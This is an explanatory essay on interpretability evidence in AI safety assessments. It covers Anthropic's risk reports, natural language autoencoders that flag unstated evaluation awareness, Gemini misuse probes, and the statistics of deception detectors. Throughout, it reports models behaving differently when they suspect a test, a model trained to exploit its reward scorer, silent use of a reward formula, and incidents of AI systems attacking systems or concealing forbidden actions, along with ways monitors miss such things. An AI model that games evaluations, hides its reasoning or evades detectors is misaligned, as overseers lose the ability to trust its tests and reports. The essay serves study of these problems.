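Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had found no sign of any, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks studying the internals of Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have noticed dangerous goals that were active in many situations, but did not expect them to notice goals that appear only in situations they hadn't examined.

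Anthropic also wrote that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter by studying a model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is lying. It therefore also relied on other evidence, such as the record of earlier models and the mistakes Opus 4.6 made. A model that sometimes deletes files by accident would probably struggle to hide a goal across a very large number of tests. Because of this other evidence, a mistaken internal finding would weaken the conclusion but not overturn it.

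Anthropic gave internal findings similar weight in April, when its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with a restricted release. Anthropic considered whether its earlier models might be misaligned and hiding it, and found this very unlikely, mainly because those models were not capable enough. It cited the "limited amount" of internal investigation it had done as further reassurance.

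*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examined SAE latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". They used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the model's behavior, so they didn't rely on the labels alone. Because of feature absorption, though, an inactive "strategic manipulation" latent wouldn't rule out manipulation.

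### Steering against evaluation awareness

In the February report, Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment tests. Opus 4.6 wrote about whether it was in a test roughly as often as its predecessor. This moderately affected its behaviour, mainly how readily it cooperated with misuse. Anthropic therefore steered the model away from recognising tests, using directions from several sources, and ran most of its important evaluations both with and without the steering.

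Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of test runs normally and in 10% when steered to suppress its recognition of the test. Its good behaviour may have depended on that recognition, although the steering may also have disrupted the model in some other way. If the rate stays at 1%, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still detect the test by other means. Steering along several directions makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

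Anthropic concluded that the problem was "adequately managed" at the model's level of capability. It based this conclusion on all its evidence, including data from real use, where the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested.

### Turning an activation into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that Anthropic had already used to audit Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before their release. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has one half that turns an activation into a description and another that rebuilds the activation from that description. The NLA's description is a few short paragraphs of English rather than a list of active latents.

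Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and outputs an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small squared error between the original and reconstructed activations, as in an SAE, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error. The NLAs the researchers tested reached 0.6 to 0.8 on the fraction of variance explained, which works like the R² for Llama-2's map.

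An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given one of its own activations in place of a word, because it has not been trained on such input. The researchers therefore began by training both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text snippet. This training alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. NLA explanations may therefore sound like a model's thoughts partly because the training summaries were written that way.

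### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

Suppose each activation contains two numbers. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the topic of the text, and the second is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the model takes the text for a test. All four combinations are equally common, so the total variance is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. Now suppose the verbalizer always states the topic correctly but writes "this is a test" at random half the time. The reconstructor will learn to ignore that statement and output 0 for the second number. The mean squared error is 0.25, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.25/9.25, or 0.97. An NLA could therefore score much higher than the real ones even if its statements about testing were no more accurate than chance.

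Even statements that were always wrong could score 1. If the verbalizer wrote "this is a test" only when the model represented the opposite, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the meaning. The training objective doesn't require words to have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far in training to keep the text readable.

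They also looked for private codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the text means. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice or order of words. These tests wouldn't detect the reversed code in the toy example, because a false statement is still false in French.

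An explanation can also score well by quoting the input. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers, so given the original text, it can recompute much of the activation even if the explanation contains nothing about how the model processed that text. The explanations do sometimes quote their input, but they are too short to reproduce all of it.

The study's results suggest that reconstruction and truth are only loosely related. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative its explanations were. This comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. On one of these tests, the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% during training. Most importantly, the explanations contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant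 as reconstruction improved.

When the researchers checked the NLA's explanations against the text that the model had read, claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

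These checks were possible because anyone can read the input. A statement such as "the model suspects a trick" cannot be checked against any text, and the researchers say their results on false claims do not cover such statements.

### Did Claude think it was being tested?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

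To measure evaluation awareness more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and produced an explanation for each token. A transcript counted as showing awareness if another language model judged that at least one of its explanations indicated awareness of an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this was true of 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% from real conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-action runs, Claude never mentioned being tested.

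Counting any one of 50 explanations makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each explanation had an independent chance p of being flagged, the share of flagged transcripts would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰,

so a rate of 26% needs a p of only about 0.6%. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Real conversations provide a fairer standard. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, two were flagged, or 4%, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this as roughly the level of noise and found that 10 of 16 evaluations scored above 5%. With only 50 transcripts, though, the true noise level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The result for SWE-bench is well clear of that range, but an evaluation that scored 6% would not be.

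Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so the researchers made three changes that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the NLA's reports changed too:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | More awareness on most evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | Awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations tested |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Awareness was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

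Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't state in its output. Alternatively, the verbalizer may do some of the recognising, since it is a copy of Opus 4.6 and may have learned what benchmarks look like. If an activation represents "a bug report in the Django software, laid out in a certain way", the verbalizer could infer that this is SWE-bench even if the original model did not. Some of its explanations do name the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle make such inferences, but think that seeing only one activation limits its ability to do so.

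The first and third checks don't distinguish the two explanations, because both change the text and therefore the clues available to the verbalizer. Steering is more informative, because pushing activations away from evaluation reduced the reports. This suggests that the reports depended partly on something the model already represented along that direction, though it could be a related property such as artificiality. Pushing activations towards evaluation and then reading "evaluation" from them shows mainly that the NLA can detect what the researchers added. A better test would use a model whose belief is known from another source, like the one Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark suspected tests with a section sign.

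The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected it less often than it appeared in Claude's written reasoning. The 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response, and even tokens right next to Claude's written suspicions had explanations that didn't mention those suspicions. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has no suspicions.

On balance, the results make it likely that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented something about being tested without writing about it. They provide much less evidence about how often this happened, and the three checks did not test whether the representation changed the model's behavior.

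### Explanations as leads

Findings from NLAs are more reliable when researchers can confirm them another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the model switched, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. That finding doesn't depend on whether the NLA described the model's activations correctly.

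The researchers also checked explanations by intervening on the model. They edited an explanation, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited versions, and used the difference between the two activations as a steering direction. In one experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering with an explanation edited to say "penalty" instead of "reward" produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. Since the edit didn't ask for odd numbers, this is good evidence that the model was using information about the reward. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt and appeared impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

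The researchers also returned to the poem about the carrot. At the end of the first line, the explanations for Opus 4.6 mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the text, which gave them a direction that changed the rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. These results add some support for planning in a second Claude model.

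To test whether NLAs help with a whole investigation, the researchers gave an AI auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its makers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, which led to habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them, so a developer who chose the wrong layer could have missed that motive.

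### The August report and an outside review

By August, Anthropic was using NLAs in its audits and had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so the models' behavior prompted the change rather than anything found inside them.

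Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning without leaving a visible trace. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the evidence for weak covert capabilities comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Mowshowitz thinks the NLA evidence gives "some reassurance", but that evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if a model is dangerous. This is a good point, because a model with something to hide has the most reason to behave differently when it recognises a test, and an average rate of awareness across ordinary tests doesn't show how likely that is.

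METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement doesn't confirm any particular finding about the models' internals, because that would have required access to the activations or at least the underlying data.

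### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

Until recently, developers could learn a good deal by reading what a model wrote while working on a problem. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that models often leave important things out of this written reasoning. But it argued that Opus 4.6 probably wasn't doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about topics it didn't write about, because the model was much weaker without written steps. A secret plan complicated enough to be dangerous would then probably leave some trace in the text.

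This argument depends on models' limited ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and newer models are improving at this. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at it than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that developers more urgently need monitors that read activations directly.

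Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. It used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts, but now gives more attention to detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding out why it happens. Lindsey mentions incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

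Developers are relying more on internal evidence because the alternative, written reasoning, is getting worse. This doesn't show that internal evidence has become more accurate. NLAs also take too much compute to replace written reasoning as a routine check, though simple probes take far less. NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

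### Google's probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. One result is a set of probes that Google runs on Gemini to catch misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and reports that probes could fail when moved from short prompts to long ones. It also reports that a low-compute probe works well in combination with a language model that checks some cases more closely.

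Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 attempts at misuse, and a probe flags 90% of those attempts and 1% of the other conversations. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A second model, which is more expensive to run, then reviews only the flagged conversations, about 1% of the total. If it keeps 95% of the correct alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, 855 correct alarms and about 500 false ones remain.

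Google can judge such a system by its errors, because people can read a conversation and decide whether it asks for help with an attack. Google does not need to decide whether the probe's direction represents "cyberattack" or merely a style of request that attackers tend to use. The difference matters only if it causes mistakes, for instance when attackers change their style, and Google can test for that with new examples. For evaluation awareness, nobody has the correct answers for Claude's real transcripts, and Anthropic's conclusion depends on whether the NLA has described the model's state correctly.

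## What evidence should a safety conclusion require?

Google can check its misuse probes by counting their mistakes, but many safety conclusions depend on claims that nobody can check so directly, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal. Researchers have proposed several standards of evidence for such claims. They disagree mainly about whether a method only has to work or whether its users also need the right explanation of why it works.

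### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure that need different remedies. Suppose a developer finds a direction that separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones and labels it "deception".

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another random seed or sample of transcripts would give a different direction |
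| Misspecification | No single direction separates the transcripts well, so even the best one explains little |
| Non-identifiability | The label "role-play" fits the direction as well as "deception" does |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The developer measured what a probe can decode and reported what the model uses |

More data and more seeds reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches. Neither helps when incompatible explanations fit equally well, which the paper describes as the deepest problem.

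It therefore asks researchers to state their task in three parts: the questions an explanation should answer, the explanations they will consider, and a measure of how wrong an answer is. An explanation e then has the error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the measure of wrongness. If the lowest error is still high, the explanations are misspecified. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the evidence doesn't identify any of them.

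The developer could ask whether the direction above is active on each of 100 transcripts. If the model deceives in exactly the transcripts where it plays a role, "deception" and "role-play" might both predict the activity perfectly. The developer could then add 20 transcripts in which the model plays an honest character. If the direction is active in 15 of them, "deception" is wrong on 15 of the 120 transcripts (12.5%) and "role-play" on 5 (4.2%). Adding questions can rule out explanations that fit perfectly but cannot create new ones, so asking fewer questions cannot break a tie. When a tie remains, the paper recommends that researchers report all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

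The other requirements are to report uncertainty, compare the result with explicit null models and state how far the claim extends. These don't have to take much compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level, and some null models take even less compute, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer. But the null model has to suit the claim. A linear probe trained afresh on rotated activations can do as well as before, so comparing against a rotation would make every linear probe look worthless. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about single neurons, because it mixes them together.

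The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That is sensible, but these hypotheses need a separate test before anyone relies on them.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Joshi and colleagues focus on mismatches between measurements and claims. They sort claims by the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, using refusal as their example.

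| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can decode refusal here | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
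| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would different activations have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence for one claim about a representation doesn't establish a stronger claim. A probe might predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents something else that affects both the probed layer and the refusal. Intervening on the probed layer can settle whether it affects refusal, but the average effect may hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts, and 70 after an intervention. A developer would want to know whether the intervention only added 20 refusals, or whether it made the model refuse all 50 prompts it used to comply with and comply with 30 it used to refuse.

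Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for this example, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the change. It is much harder to show that a component is necessary, or that it is the only mechanism, because another component may take over when researchers remove it.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often the wording of papers goes beyond their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording as a stronger kind of claim than the method supports. In 12.4%, that reading was two levels too strong, as when a paper measures a probe's accuracy and says the model "encodes" the information.

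These percentages depend heavily on how the claims were coded. If conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count, the 53.5% falls to 47.0%, and an automated rerun with the same AI model gave 41.9%. Seven AI models agreed only moderately about how strong each claim's wording was. The researchers warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, since many people write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can decode something. Google's study of its Gemini probes, one of two papers they cite as examples of careful wording, describes how well the probes perform and makes no claims about what Gemini represents.

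### Is it enough that a method works?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to judge methods by their results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently in tests than in real use, and then a "proxy task" that measures progress toward that goal on today's models.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but the rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The DeepMind team also learned more about SAEs from proxy tasks, such as comparing SAE-based probes with ordinary ones, than from reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small an error would be good enough.

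*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" adds that a practical benchmark without a null model can still produce false findings. In the Sonnet case, some of the 8% could be a side effect of the steering, as the DeepMind team acknowledges. Steering equally hard in random directions would help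 measure that side effect.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that task scores crowd out understanding. Internal methods take more effort than the simpler methods they compete with, so the research that survives is whatever scores well. This is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but the DeepMind team accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting an intervention's effect before running it.

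The evidence a safety conclusion should require depends on whether anyone can count the method's errors. Google can count them when the method detects misuse, so good results are enough there. When the goal is to detect deception by a future model, nobody can count the errors in advance, so a developer has to argue that the proxy used for testing resembles real deception in the relevant ways. That argument can be no stronger than the explanation of why the method works.

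### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for using interpretability to evaluate models. Claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove them wrong. Other researchers must be able to reproduce them, and they must predict what the model will do in new cases.

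Their main example is a translation from English into Spanish. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but its Spanish translation has to. Suppose one neuron makes the model use the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron may detect doctors, which would be a bias, or it may detect men. Both readings fit any number of similar sentences, so reproducing the result doesn't show which is correct. They make different predictions about a male nurse, and a developer needs to know which is correct before editing the neuron, because there may be no bias to remove.

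Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and conclude that none meets all three conditions. SAEs fail on reproducibility, attention maps fail on all three, and probing gets the top rating only for reproducibility. The ratings are judgements made without a scoring procedure. Probing's top rating looks generous, since Noël found that rewording the contrasting prompts could reverse a trend in probe scores. Applying the conditions to particular claims makes more sense than applying them to whole methods. For example, the claim that BERT uses grammatical number does well on all three, even though other claims based on probes don't.

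### What can behaviour settle?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that claims about a model's beliefs, desires or intentions need evidence from its behaviour in many situations. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on the practical stakes.

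A state of acceptance could be accurate, fairly coherent and influential, and so largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. A probe trained on true and false statements probably couldn't distinguish it from belief. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the evidence or the stakes and see whether the model still treats the statement as true. A model might treat "this code is secure" as true during a routine task, but not when a bank's systems depend on it.

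This is a good argument against relying on a probe tested in one narrow setting. It is weaker against probes in general, because researchers can also record activations while they vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, but expect them to contribute less than the study of behaviour. Relying mainly on behaviour is a problem for safety because a deceptive model would control its behaviour. Friedman and Duede mention that models may act differently when they detect observation, but leave open how behavioural tests should allow for this.

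Potts also puts behaviour first, at least for now, although he defends interpretability against people who dismiss the whole field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), he points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things. He also lists improvements to AI models that came from studying their internals.

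The criticism Potts finds hardest to answer is that interpretability has not helped with safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developer fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals revealed the problem beforehand. If Potts had to stake his livelihood on assessing a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. He would use internal methods to strengthen those tests and to prepare for the time when they stop working. He wrote this in August 2025. By the end of the year, the DeepMind team could point to Sonnet 4.5 as a case where the tests had stopped working and an internal method helped.

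### Matching the evidence to the claim

*When should we trust a latent representation* describes a hypothetical direction labelled "malicious cyber planning" that predicts that behaviour well. Removing the direction stops the behaviour, and adding it causes the behaviour. The direction is later found to be active during compiler optimisation and security competitions too. The label was wrong even though the earlier results still hold, so the post recommends separately assessing how well a signal predicts, whether it has a causal effect, and whether the evidence favours its label over competing ones.

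The table below applies the same idea to five claims, with requirements that reflect the errors described in earlier sections.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A probe beats a text-only baseline on new examples. If the claim is that the model learned the property, the probe also beats the same analysis of untrained networks. |
| The model uses it | Changing it changes the output in the predicted way, more than equally large random changes do, with little effect on anything else. Patching the whole component agrees. |
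| It means what its label says | The label predicts activity better than its main rivals do on examples chosen to separate them, and the result survives rewording. |
| The finding holds in deployment | The developer has measured error rates, at a threshold fixed in advance, on data like those in deployment, including long conversations and attempts at evasion. |
| The property is absent | The method has a known, high detection rate on cases like the feared one, and the search covered enough cases to include some if they existed. |

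These five do not build on one another in order. A monitor can work in deployment by reading information that the model never uses. It can work even if its direction has the wrong label, provided the developer has measured the monitor's errors and finds them acceptable. Conversely, even strong evidence that a model uses some property in short test prompts doesn't establish how a detector will perform on a week-long coding task.

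### When is finding nothing evidence?

"We found no sign of deception" is reassuring only if the search would probably have found deception. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden flaw, d the chance that an audit detects such a flaw, and f the chance that it reports one in a sound model. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

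Suppose the probability of a flaw before the audit, p, is 10%, and the rate at which the audit wrongly flags sound models, f, is 5%. If the audit detects 90% of flaws, finding nothing lowers the probability of a flaw to 1.2%. If it detects 15%, the probability only falls to 9.0%. If it detects 5%, the same as f, the probability stays at 10% and the audit provides no information. A 15% detection rate is realistic, because auditors who had an NLA but not the training data found the modified Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden motive at most 15% of the time.

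To estimate d, researchers need models with known flaws. The DeepMind team describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. Such an exercise should also include models without a planted goal. Otherwise, auditors who know there is something to find may keep searching until they find it, and the results would not show how often they report a flaw in a sound model.

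A few successful audits are not enough. If auditors find the flaw in ten models out of ten, their method could still miss up to 26% of such flaws, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, they would need to succeed on 59 models out of 59. Both figures assume that the planted flaws are a fair sample of the ones that matter. A goal that researchers train into a model over a few days may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually in ordinary training. The type of flaw also matters a lot, as it did for the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested.

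The search also has to be large enough. If a model deceives in one transcript in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. A developer whose detector catches 95% of cases would need to search about 31,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* treats it as obvious that current techniques are unreliable for finding deception, but is much less confident about future ones. For instance, large numbers of AI researchers might inspect every latent of an SAE in detail. That would greatly expand the search, but it wouldn't reveal a concept for which the SAE has no latent.

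### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million transcripts:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
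| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. A paper might still report an excellent score for this detector, because these error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.998 if the scores of honest and deceptive transcripts follow bell curves of equal width.

The false alarms dominate because honest transcripts are much more common. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one honest transcript in 10,500. To be confident that the rate was that low, a developer would need to test over 30,000 honest transcripts without a false alarm. Most datasets in the studies of lie detection and evaluation awareness are far too small for this.

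A second detector can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, it would keep about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. If both detectors react to role-play, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

### Starting an investigation or justifying a release

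A detector's flags can be a good reason to investigate even if 99% of them are false. The 10,094 flagged transcripts include 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, while a random sample of the same size would include about one. If a language model can read each flagged transcript for a few cents, reviewing them all is cheap. At this stage the developer doesn't need to know what the detector's direction represents or whether the model uses it, because the transcripts will provide the evidence.

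When a developer uses the detector to justify a release, a missed case becomes the serious error, and false alarms are mostly an inconvenience. In the example, only one unflagged transcript in about 198,000 is deceptive, but this figure depends on the 95% detection rate, and the model may deceive in ways that the detector's training examples didn't include. If the deception is of a new kind and the detector catches only 20% of it, the detector misses 80 cases instead of 5. The total number of alarms falls from 10,094 to 10,019, which is less than the ordinary variation in false alarms, so the developer would have no reason to notice.

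A release decision that relies on internal evidence therefore needs error rates from realistic data and a detection rate from planted flaws that resemble the feared one (the last two rows of the table of claims). It also needs other evidence that would still support the decision if the internal finding were wrong, which is roughly how Anthropic's risk reports use such findings. Delaying a release requires much less evidence, because a mistaken delay wastes time and money but releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to undo.

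The same finding can be enough to cast doubt on a safety test but not enough to justify releasing a model. The rise in Sonnet 4.5's misaligned behaviour under steering was a good reason to distrust the original tests, even if the steered direction represented something slightly different from evaluation awareness. If the rate had stayed at 0%, that would not have justified a release, because the model might still have detected the test.

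How the developer responds to an alarm also matters. The DeepMind team warns that optimising too hard for a proxy produces something that fits the proxy's quirks. If a developer keeps changing a model until the detector stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now deceive in a way the detector misses. To tell which has happened, the developer needs a test that played no part in the changes.
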